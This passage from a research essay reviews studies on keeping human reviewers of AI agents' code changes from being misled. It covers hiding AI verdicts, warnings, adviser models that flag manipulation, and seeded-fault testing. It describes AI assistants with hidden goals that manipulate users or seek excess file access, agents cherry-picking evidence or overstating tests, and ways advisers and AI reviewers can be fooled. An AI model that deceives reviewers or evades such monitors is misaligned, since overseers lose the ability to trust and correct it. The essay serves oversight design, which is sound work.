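Judging first protected people when the AI was wrong but cost them some of its help when it was right. On findings where experts seldom disagree, and the correct answer is therefore clearest, the results were:

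| | Saw the AI's results at once | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

These differences are small, and the study had only 19 participants. Across all findings, accuracy was 91% for those who saw the results immediately and 90% for those who judged first. Neither number is informative, because only about 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who marked everything absent would have scored 93%.

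For findings that needed immediate care, radiologists agreed with the AI's flags about equally often whether they judged before or after seeing them (67% and 65%). For other findings, the order changed the agreement rate by 11 percentage points. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the critical findings. If so, requiring reviewers to judge first may help most with the parts of a review they would otherwise skim.

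Judging first did not noticeably slow the radiologists down. Both groups averaged just over three minutes per image, although individuals varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. Radiologists who judged first found the AI less useful.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared several ways to interrupt people's quick agreement with an AI. They showed online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of its confidence. Others faced one of three obstacles, which the researchers called cognitive forcing functions. They had to decide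 before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers analysed results from 199 people.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The obstacles reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but on questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy did not improve. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people facing the obstacles were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw its suggestion at once. Because the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, this small loss cancelled out most of the gain on the rest. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same rates would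 make people facing the obstacles about four percentage points less accurate overall.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three obstacles. The experiment therefore supports slowing people down, but it doesn't show that making an initial judgement works better than waiting 30 seconds.

Participants rated the systems with obstacles as more complex. The benefits went mostly to people who enjoy demanding mental work, and those people liked and trusted the obstacles less than the immediate display. An organisation that introduces forced judgements may therefore meet resistance from the reviewers who benefit most. The size of the effect may also differ in code review, because changing a meal is a low-stakes task that took a few seconds' thought.

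### Fact-checkers who saw only the evidence

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried removing the AI's opinion altogether in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked people to decide whether 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers to real users' questions were accurate. Specially trained raters had already established which ones were.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, chose word-for-word quotations as evidence, explained what the evidence showed, and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

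The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

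They then tested what to show the people handling the difficult sentences. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw either nothing from the fact-checker or some part of its output. The figures for three of these groups show the main result. The 45% is calculated from the published averages.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
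|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and chosen quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus explanation and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Adding the explanation and verdict made the AI more helpful when it was right and much more harmful when it was wrong. Showing its confidence as well did not solve the problem. People also did significantly worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its verdict and confidence without an explanation. These effects occurred even though the screen warned people in several places that the material could be misleading.

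The quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Search results without chosen quotations made little difference (68.7% overall). Showing two opposing explanations, a simple form of debate, also made little difference (64.9%). The debate version contained about twice as much text as any other, and nobody had trained the fact-checker to argue both sides.

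The harm from showing explanations and verdicts is the better supported of the two main findings, because chance would very rarely produce so large a drop. The overall benefit of showing only evidence is less certain. It was significant compared with no help (p = 0.023), but it was the only significant improvement among nine such comparisons, and the 73.3% was not reliably better than the 69.8%.

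A bonus worth an hour's pay for good accuracy did not remove the over-reliance. This is a better test of incentives than Recchia and colleagues' because the bonus depended on people's own ratings.

### The benefit disappeared with practice

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw only the evidence, so they could take a majority vote on each difficult sentence. Combining those votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for people with no help. This is the paper's main result, but the unassisted ratings came from an earlier round, and many of the people had practised since.

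A later experiment ran the two versions at the same time. Combined accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the evidence, so the evidence had lost nearly all of its advantage. People working alone had become better at the task, scoring 74.1% on the difficult sentences, up from 67.3%, and seeing the evidence no longer improved on that. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

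So help that is useful to a newcomer may be useless to the same person a few months later, and an organisation would have to keep testing whether it still works. The login engineer is closer to the practised raters than to the newcomers, at least in general skill. For someone like that, these results support hiding the agent's verdict more strongly than they support expecting much help from the evidence it chooses.

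Sending people only the cases where the AI is unsure also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that their model was about as confident when wrong as when right. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3% when they combined the model's answers with people's. When they showed people the model's two most likely answers on low-confidence questions, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because people adopted correct suggestions. People rarely succeeded in overruling wrong ones.

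### When the first judgement sticks

A reviewer who has already chosen an answer may stick to it despite good advice. The veterinary radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's results, including about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. The published averages imply that the AI was right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. The radiologists avoided some of the AI's mistakes, but largely because they ignored its results.

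Participants in the first study by Recchia and colleagues wrote down a probability before questioning GPT-3.5, but still ended up accepting about 63% of its errors. They were close to guessing at the start, so they had little reason to stick to their first answers, whereas the radiologists had years of experience. Recording a judgement first probably protects reviewers more when they know more, but also makes the knowledgeable ones stubborn.

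Linear sequential unmasking could make that stubbornness worse, since it restricts later changes. But the rule that lets examiners add to their analysis without deleting from it suggests a way to limit the damage. After reading the rationale, the engineer could add a new concern about the code, but to withdraw one they had already recorded, they would need a colleague who had not read the rationale to look at the same lines. The agent could then help the engineer notice missed problems without being able to talk them out of problems they had already found.

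### What a hidden rationale would have told the reviewer

The DeepMind results allow a rough estimate of what reviewers lose when they don't see an explanation and verdict. People who saw them were about seven points more accurate when the AI was right than people who saw only the evidence, and about 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. If *q* is the share of cases the AI gets right, then

gain from showing them = (q × 7) − ((1 − q) × 19).

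Hiding the AI's explanation and verdict stops improving average accuracy when the AI is right about 73% of the time, and lowers it above that. Suppose the same rates applied to 100 code changes, ten of them faulty, and the agent called all 100 sound. Engineers who saw only the evidence would catch about two more faulty changes than those who also saw the explanation and verdict, but would reject about six more sound ones. Hiding them is still worthwhile if a missed fault does more than about three times as much harm as a needless rejection, which is likely for login code.

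A rationale can contain background the reviewer needs as well as arguments for approval. The changed lines will make little sense to the engineer unless she knows that customers could not log in. The organisation can give her that background from the original bug report, which a person wrote before the agent began work, and still withhold the claim that the change is safe.

### Who chooses the evidence?

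Showing only evidence gives considerable power to whoever selects it. In the DeepMind experiments, software guaranteed that every quotation was genuine, but the fact-checker chose which ones to show. Its choices did no detectable harm when its verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence in those cases may have been sound and the mistake may have come later in the reasoning.

That explanation holds only if the AI selects evidence honestly. The researchers had trained the fact-checker to look for evidence on both sides, and people could search the web themselves. An agent optimizing for approval could choose true quotations that all supported one side, and a reader who saw no verdict might be less suspicious of them. The experiments did not test this possibility.

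A human case manager would only partly solve the problem, because they have to read the rationale to decide what to remove, and may be persuaded by it. A case manager persuaded that the deleted lines were routine cleanup might leave them out as irrelevant. For code, the organisation can avoid much of this problem by deciding in advance what the engineer sees. If software always shows the engineer every deleted line and a list of changed functions that no test covers, neither the agent nor a colleague decides whether to mention the password limit.

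## Can warnings or a second AI protect the reviewer?

If a reviewer has to read an agent's rationale, an organisation can still print a warning above it or have a second AI system read the same material and point out anything suspicious. A printed warning is the closest counterpart to a judge's instruction to disregard evidence, but it can come earlier. Jurors usually get the instruction after the evidence has begun to shape their view of the case, whereas the engineer can learn that the agent often overstates its testing before he or she reads that the login change is "safe to merge".

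### Believing the warning and using the video anyway

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested early warnings on deepfakes, AI-made videos that appear to show people saying or doing things they never did. In two of the three experiments, Americans watched what looked like secret footage of a local official, John Carter, admitting he had taken a bribe. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the admission. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

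The larger of the two had 275 participants. Some watched a deepfake and others watched real footage of an actor reading the same script. Beforehand, they saw no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video was a known deepfake. Their average guilt ratings were:

| | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
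| Real footage | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

The control group's average was −0.29. By the measure used for the jury experiments, the specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect. No instruction in the wiretap experiment removed as large a share, though the materials and scales were too different for a close comparison.

Some people used the video even though they believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the specific warning said afterwards that they thought the video was fake. Of those 52, 28 still judged Carter guilty and gave the content of the video as a reason. Only 12 of the 100 people in the control group did so.

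Because Carter is fictional, some participants may have answered the way people do when they call a film character a murderer, while knowing that they are watching a film. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule out this explanation, although no participant's written explanation suggested it.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. A specific warning again reduced but did not eliminate the video's effect on guilt ratings. However, warned participants were told only that the content was "likely to be false", so they could reasonably have given the accusation a little weight.

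In their second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Discrediting her lowered guilt ratings, but the warning then made less of a difference. Even together, the warning and the bad reputation removed only about half of the video's effect. If an organisation knows that an agent invented a test result, it should therefore delete the result rather than leave it in the rationale with a warning.

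Warnings can also make people doubt good evidence. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, the general warning lowered guilt ratings for the real footage too, although it didn't make people more likely to think either video was fake. In an earlier experiment, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers told participants that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Just 21.6% picked only the deepfake, while nearly half chose more than one video. A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" could similarly make the engineer warier of every rationale without helping to find the faulty one.

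### Does it help to know that an AI wrote it?

Several laws and proposed laws would require labels on AI-generated content. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy question, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

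The messages moved people's support for a policy by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion or on how accurate people thought the messages were. The study was large enough to make it unlikely that the AI label reduced persuasion by more than about two points compared with no label.

Ignoring the label may have been reasonable, because the researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages, and an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it. They had also called the AI an expert, which may have offset any distrust. In any case, reviewers would learn nothing new from a label, because they already know an AI system produced the material.

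### When a claim becomes familiar

Reviewers may read the same claim many times, and repetition makes claims easier to believe. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements, then later rate the truth of a mix of those statements and new ones. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer. The usual explanation is that a statement is easier to process the second time, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

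Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies' tendency to report large effects, they found that repeating a statement raised its truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, a small but reliable effect. The effect was about as strong for false statements as for true ones. Warning people that some statements might be false made no clear difference, but asking them to judge each statement's truth when they first saw it reduced the effect to 0.10.

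Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested this on content moderators, whose work resembles a reviewer's. Moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, so they see many false claims. During a work shift, 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, rated how interesting they found 16 COVID-19 headlines. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones.

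In a second experiment with 239 moderators, some started by rating how accurate headlines were instead of how interesting they were. Familiarity made false headlines more believable to moderators who had rated interest, but not to those who had rated accuracy. Rating accuracy first also worked in general samples of 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines.

The original gain was only about three percentage points, and each person saw a headline once before rating its accuracy. Moderators who see the same rumour every day for months might be affected more. But Ye and colleagues report that the protection people get from judging truth early seems to fade after about two days, and Lin and colleagues tested that protection within a single session.

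It is also unclear how far the effect applies to an agent's stock phrases, because a phrase like "Safe to merge" makes a new claim about a different change each time. The effect is a closer match for an agent that answers three questions in a row by repeating that the company's firewall blocks password guessing. The moderator study suggests asking the engineer to mark that claim as true, false or unchecked the first time it appears, before it becomes familiar.

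### Warnings at the moment of manipulation

A notice written in advance can't refer to what the agent will say. Two recent experiments instead used software that monitored a conversation and warned people as the manipulation happened.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Without any protection, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. When an animated dog on the screen warned them as the manipulation happened, they followed 53.7%. Briefing people on manipulative tactics beforehand made no significant difference.

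Making people write a response to each warning did not help either. Compliance in that group was 63.0%, not reliably different from the rate with no protection or with the simple warning. With about thirty people per group, the study was too small to rule out a benefit, but it gives no support for adding written responses.

The warnings worked even though participants rarely reported noticing manipulation. They could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the warnings did not significantly increase their awareness of manipulation afterwards. An organisation that tests a warning by asking reviewers whether they noticed anything could therefore miss its benefit.

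In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested more detailed warnings on 488 people who asked for advice from an AI system with a harmful hidden goal. The interface named the tactic in each message, highlighted the words that used it, and explained which hidden goal it might serve. People who saw these warnings moved 78% less towards the system's goal than people who did not.

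An early version also had a side panel that listed every tactic so far. The 12 people who tried it found the panel overwhelming and rarely used it, but they did read short labels placed under a message. An engineer with twenty changes to review would probably do the same.

Everyone in the DISARM experiment talked to a manipulative system, so the result can't show whether the warnings would have made people distrust an honest one. A warning that made people reject all advice would have scored even better.

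### A second AI as adviser

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested an adviser model, a second AI system that watches an exchange and privately warns the reviewer of manipulation. Each of their 120 participants made four decisions after talking each one over with an AI assistant. The assistant had a hidden goal in two of the conversations, chosen at random, and was honest in the other two.

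Some participants had the adviser throughout and others never did. After each message from the assistant, the adviser either sent the participant a short note with one suggested action or sent nothing. It could read the conversation but not the assistant's private reasoning, and it couldn't block anything. The assistant ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the adviser ran on the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

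Without the adviser, assistants with a hidden goal got their way 65.4% of the time. With it, they succeeded 30.4% of the time. The benefit varied by decision:

| Decision | What the dishonest assistant wanted | Fall in its success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a fund | The fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 points |
| Giving a coding agent access to files | Access to the user's whole home folder | 39 points |
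| Choosing a plan to present to a board | A bold plan with a worse likely payoff | 38 points |
| Hiring | The weaker of two candidates | 19 points |

The trial had no group that decided without any AI, so some of the 65.4% might have made the same choice anyway. That doesn't affect the comparison between people with and without the adviser.

The fall in the hiring scenario was not statistically significant (p = 0.0985), even on a one-tailed test. The adviser may still have helped, since there were only about thirty hiring conversations with it and thirty without. But hiring is also the decision in which manipulation looks most like ordinary disagreement. An assistant that keeps mentioning one candidate's weaknesses may be manipulating the user or just doing its job, whereas a coding agent that asks for someone's entire home folder to build a simple website is plainly asking for too much.

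The adviser had the same difficulty with honest assistants. In one hiring conversation, it warned a participant that the assistant was trying to overturn their decision, when the assistant had only raised doubts about their preferred candidate. In the investment scenario, it treated honest advice to maximise expected returns as possible manipulation, which encouraged some people to take too little risk.

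When the assistant was honest, people with the adviser made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often across the four scenarios than people without it. Not all of this drop was harmful, because when an honest coding agent asked for access to a folder, people with the adviser often offered it particular files instead, which is arguably better practice. In the board scenario, the adviser nudged people towards the better choice even when the assistant was honest.

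### When is the advice worth having?

Half of the assistants in the trial were manipulative, which is far more than most reviewers would expect to meet. Whether an adviser is worthwhile depends on that share, which can be called *m*. Suppose a decision that goes wrong through manipulation costs *k* times as much as one that goes wrong because the adviser raised a false alarm. The adviser breaks even when

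m × 35.0 × k = (1 − m) × 8.6,

which gives

m = 8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 35.0k).

If both mistakes are equally harmful (*k* = 1), the adviser does more good than harm when more than about 20% of exchanges are manipulative. The threshold falls to about 2.4% if a manipulated decision is ten times as harmful as the other mistake, and to about 0.25% if it is a hundred times as harmful.

Suppose these rates held across 1,000 code changes, and the agent tried to mislead the engineer about ten of them. The adviser would prevent three or four bad decisions and cause about 85 new ones, such as rejecting a sound change. Using the adviser would be worthwhile only if approving a sabotaged change did more than about 24 times as much harm as one of those 85 mistakes. That is easy to believe for a change to login code, but not for a change to the wording of a help page.

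These thresholds are rough, mainly because the trial measured the harm less precisely than the benefit. Each group had about 120 conversations with honest assistants, so the true harm could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 16 points or more. At 16 points, the threshold would be about 31% with equal stakes and 4.4% with stakes of ten to one.

The calculation also assumes that people respond to the adviser in the same way however often it is wrong, which seems unlikely. In simulated conversations, the adviser sent somewhat more than twice as many high-risk warnings about manipulative assistants as about honest ones. If the ratio were exactly two and 5% of conversations were manipulative, only about one high-risk warning in ten would come from a manipulative conversation. Reviewers who learned this from experience might start to ignore the adviser. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite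 research in which people got used to repeated computer security warnings, though more slowly when the warnings' appearance changed.

### Can a weaker model advise against a stronger one?

A reviewer most needs an adviser when the agent is more capable than anyone available to check it, but the adviser may then be less capable than the agent too. Wachowiak and colleagues tested this in simulations where AI models also played the person making the decision. Their 14 scenarios included the four from the human trial and others, such as one in which a sandboxed AI asks its operator for internet access.

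Without an adviser, manipulative models succeeded 34.7% of the time. With one, they succeeded 12.3% of the time. The researchers then compared advisers of different strengths from the same family of models:

| Adviser | Manipulative model's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak (the same model as the one being advised) | 13.5% |
| Medium | 12.8% |
| Strong (the same model as the manipulator) | 10.8% |

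Even the weakest adviser provided most of the protection. One likely reason is that recognising a guilt trip or false urgency takes less skill than using it well. The same may not be true of a well-disguised technical fault. To warn the engineer about the login change, the adviser would have to understand that the four deleted lines limited the number of password attempts, and skill at spotting flattery wouldn't help it do that.

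Warnings also worked better when the adviser could explain its concern. Manipulative models then succeeded 23 percentage points less often than when the adviser could only announce a risk. This fits the jury research, in which a specific reason to distrust evidence sometimes worked much better than a bare instruction. Simply telling the decision-making model to be sceptical worked fairly well, though several of the advisers worked better. Some of the adviser's benefit may therefore come from general caution, which is easier to produce but also makes people reject good advice.

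The simulations are more useful for comparing advisers than for predicting what people will do. The simulated decision-makers usually followed the adviser much more closely than people did. The adviser also did more damage than in the human trial when the assistant was honest, reducing success by 14.8 points. At those rates, the break-even share with equal stakes is about 40%, twice the figure from the human trial.

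### Misleading the adviser

Nobody has tested an adviser on professional reviewers over weeks of work. The participants in the human trial were members of the public, made four decisions in one session, and had no colleagues to consult. An experienced engineer might be better at dismissing false alarms, but might also dismiss correct warnings. Participants rated their trust in the adviser at an average of 3.9 out of 5, so people might start to over-rely on it.

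The manipulative assistants were also an easier test for the adviser than assistants trained to evade it would be, because they were only instructed to pursue a hidden goal. Training an assistant to avoid the adviser's warnings would reward both honest behaviour and undetected manipulation, and could favour whichever was easier to learn. RLHF creates the same problem with human raters, but an AI adviser can give millions of verdicts without the fatigue and wages that human rating involves.

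AI reviewers do have weaknesses that such training could find. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried dozens of rewordings of the abstracts of rejected scientific papers and got significantly higher scores from AI reviewers for about 38% of the papers without changing the research. An adviser that reads an agent's rationale is exposed to the same kind of influence as the engineer it is supposed to protect. It might be safer for the adviser to read the code and the original bug report and record its concerns before it sees the rationale, but the trial did not test this.

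A misled adviser could leave the engineer worse off than no adviser, because the engineer may take the absence of a warning as approval. Spearing and colleagues cite research in which warnings on some misleading items made people more likely to believe the items without warnings, although other studies found that warnings reduced trust in everything. An engineer who sees no warning beside the login change may reasonably conclude that two AI systems judged it safe, even though one wrote the rationale and the other was misled by it.

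## How would a review process built on this evidence work?

The evidence so far suggests an order for reviewing the login change. The organisation would hide most of what the agent wrote, have the engineer judge the code, and only then show the engineer the agent's case and a case against it. Each step guards against one or two of the ways to reach a wrong decision: relying on material that shouldn't affect it, being misled by how true material is presented, and deferring to a source that seems to know better.

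### The login change, step by step

When the agent submits its forty-line change, a gatekeeper, which is mostly software, receives it before the engineer does. It reruns the 212 tests and collects the changed code, every deleted line, a list of changed functions that no test covers, and the original bug report. It withholds the rationale and hides any comments the agent wrote in the code. A colleague who won't decide the case handles the remaining material, such as a remark in the bug report's discussion thread that the manager is impatient. AISI lists "redactors or paraphrasers" among the tools it wants researchers to develop for human auditors, though their purpose there is to protect confidential information.

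Before opening the code, the engineer reads the bug report and writes down that an acceptable fix must let customers log in again, keep accounts as well protected as before, and include a test for every changed behaviour. The engineer then studies the code and the test results and records a first judgement. Suppose they skim past the four deleted lines that limited password attempts and write "85% likely to be safe".

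The reviewer next reads the agent's rationale, on a form with no space for "safe to merge". The agent fills in what it changed and why, which checks it ran, and what those checks did not cover. Beside this, software shows the agent's record as a count, such as how many had to be reversed out of its last 100 changes that passed every test.

A second AI system then argues that the change is unsafe and quotes the four deleted lines. The engineer looks them up, rejects the change, and writes: "Removes the password limit. I missed it until I read the opposing case." From a few hundred notes like this, the organisation would learn which steps catch faults and which only take up time.

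If the engineer had objected to the deletion at the start but then changed their mind because of the rationale, a colleague who hadn't read the rationale would have to check the same lines before the engineer could withdraw the objection.

| Step | Route to error | Support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper withholds material | Irrelevant material, deference | Direct for hiding an AI's verdict, by analogy for the rest | Staff time, and context the engineer may need |
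| Engineer writes criteria | Misleading presentation | Absent | A few minutes |
| Engineer records a first judgement | Deference | Direct but mixed | Less help from the agent when it is right |
| Rationale in standard wording | Misleading presentation | Mostly by analogy with expert testimony | Keeping the agent's record up to date |
| Opposing case | Misleading presentation, especially omissions | Direct for stories and factual claims, not for engineers reviewing code | About 11 minutes, if it takes as long as the COVID-19 debates |
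| Decision with reasons for any change | Deference | By analogy with forensic science | A colleague's time when the engineer drops an objection |
| Replacing an exposed engineer | Irrelevant material, deference | By analogy with courts | A second review |

Written criteria have the weakest support, since no experiment on AI review seems to have tested them separately. They still take little enough effort to be worth trying. An engineer who has just written that accounts must stay as well protected as before has a reason to look for missing protections.

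The combined benefit of these steps will be smaller than the sum of their separate benefits, because the engineer will catch some faults in the first reading that the opposing case would also have revealed.

### When the reviewer has already seen too much

Sooner or later someone will paste the agent's rationale into the team's chat before the engineer has looked at the code. When jurors in court learn something they shouldn't have, and the judge thinks telling them to disregard it can't repair the damage, the judge can declare a mistrial, which ends the trial without a verdict. A new jury can then hear the case from the beginning.

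Law firms can avoid the problem by giving documents first to a separate team that does no other work on the case. Some of the documents may be privileged, such as letters between the other side and its lawyers, and somebody has to read them to find out. The team removes the privileged documents, passes on the rest, and doesn't discuss what it read with the lawyers who will argue the case. If one of those lawyers reads a privileged letter anyway, a court may take them off the case.

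In the login review, the gatekeeper fills the role of the separate team, and replacing the engineer is the equivalent of a mistrial. No experiment has tested replacing reviewers of AI output. The argument for doing so is that people told to disregard material are usually still influenced by it and are poor judges of how much, while a new engineer won't have seen it.

An organisation can also replace people for smaller exposures than a judge would, because a mistrial can waste weeks of work, whereas a new engineer may need only twenty minutes. Reading the whole rationale before judging login code seems a good enough reason to replace a reviewer. A stray compliment probably isn't, and neither is any exposure when the change only rewords a help page.

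Whoever orders the replacement should do so before anyone knows the first engineer's decision. Otherwise a manager who wants the change merged could claim an exposure each time an engineer objects. If each engineer has a 40% chance of approving a faulty change, the chance that at least one of three will approve it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. An agent shouldn't gain extra chances either. If it hides arguments where the gatekeeper can't strip them out, such as in function names, the organisation should send the change back to be rewritten before assigning another engineer.

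### Measuring the protection

An organisation can test its safeguards by adding changes with faults it already knows about to the ordinary review queue. Software randomly decides whether the engineer sees each of these changes with or without the agent's rationale. The engineers know that the queue contains such changes, but not which ones. Software keeps the known faults out of the live system even if an engineer approves them.

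Detection is the share of faulty changes that engineers reject. Suppose they reject 60% of the faulty changes they see without a rationale and 40% of those they see with one. The agent presented every change as correct, so over-reliance in the second group is 60%, the share of faulty changes those engineers approved. But engineers who saw no rationale approved 40%, so the rationale accounts for only 20 of the 60 percentage points. The organisation should also seed sound changes, because a rationale that makes engineers miss some faults may also keep them from rejecting good code.

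The number of faulty items needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that isn't there to 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of the expected size (the power). For rates of 60% and 40%,

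n = (1.96 × √0.5 + 0.84 × √0.48)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 97.

The experiment therefore needs about 194 faulty items. With only 30 in each group, it would have about a one in three chance of finding the difference. Smaller differences require many more items, and telling 55% from 45% takes about 392 per group.

Suppose ten engineers each review twenty changes a day, and one change in 100 is a seeded fault. Together they will see two seeded faults a day, so the experiment will take 97 working days. The formula treats every decision as independent, but decisions by the same engineer will resemble each other. Randomising within each engineer's queue helps, because each engineer then contributes to both groups. The same design can compare the full procedure with an ordinary review.

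Finding suitable faults may be harder than doing the statistics. The obvious source is the agent's past mistakes, but the organisation knows only about those that somebody noticed. Those mistakes may be easier to spot than the ones still hidden in its code, and if so, the measured detection rate will be too high. The test would be harder if the organisation paid someone to plant subtler faults and had the agent or another model write a convincing rationale for each.

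Overall accuracy is a tempting shortcut, since most organisations already count how many decisions turn out to be right. When faults are rare, it can point the wrong way. Here are three ways of reviewing 1,000 changes, ten of them faulty:

| | Faulty changes caught | Sound changes rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 99.0% |
| Review without the rationale | 6 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97.6% |
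| Review with the rationale | 4 of 10 | 10 of 990 | 98.4% |

The figures are invented. The rationale raises the engineers' overall accuracy, but they miss two more faults. Approving everything without reading it gives the highest accuracy.

### What happens when faults are rare

Medicine and airport security have studied rare faults for longer than software companies have. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe seeded 100 breast X-rays, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal hospital workload of 14 radiologists who had agreed to take part. Over the nine months of the study, this raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the seeded cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers that the group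 had missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the second reading took place in a laboratory and everyone knew it was a study. But radiologists had more reason to be careful when they thought the patients were real, so the difference in setting probably doesn't explain the result.

When problems are rare, people seem to want more evidence before they raise an alarm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that no target was present, but they did not reliably get worse at telling targets from everything else. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the true shift may be smaller than the average. If the last fifty changes an engineer reviewed were sound, both the rarity of problems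 and a confident rationale push the engineer toward approving the next one.

Most remedies for this have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a project in which researchers tried seven, including having two people search together and making people answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and those also increased false alarms.

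Seeded cases may improve reviewers' detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a T or an O among similar letters, and scattered extra targets through the task. After each extra target, the screen showed where it was. In one experiment with 32 students, detection of the ordinary rare targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no detectable rise in false alarms. In another, students who saw only one of the two letters as an extra target got better at finding that letter but not the other.

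If code review works the same way, engineers who see only seeded login faults will get better at spotting login faults but no better at spotting an agent's new kind of mistake, so the seeded faults need to vary. Searching for letters is very different from reading code, but airports already do something similar with real inspectors. Becker and colleagues describe a system, required in many countries, that projects fake guns and explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells screeners immediately when they have found one. In the United States, screeners whose monthly scores fall below a standard must retrain.

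Using seeded cases to measure detection conflicts with using them to improve it. Evans and colleagues kept their measurement realistic by inserting cases so slowly that no radiologist reported recognising one. Becker and colleagues added 50 extra targets to 150 ordinary trials, which improved detection because it made targets seem common. An organisation that wants both could seed a few faults for most of the year to learn its real detection rate, then seed many more, with feedback, before a risky release.

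Feedback on every decision might backfire. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "nothing there" in studies that gave feedback after every item, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that nothing was there. It would be safer to give engineers feedback on the seeded faults but not on routine approvals.

### Fatigue and workload

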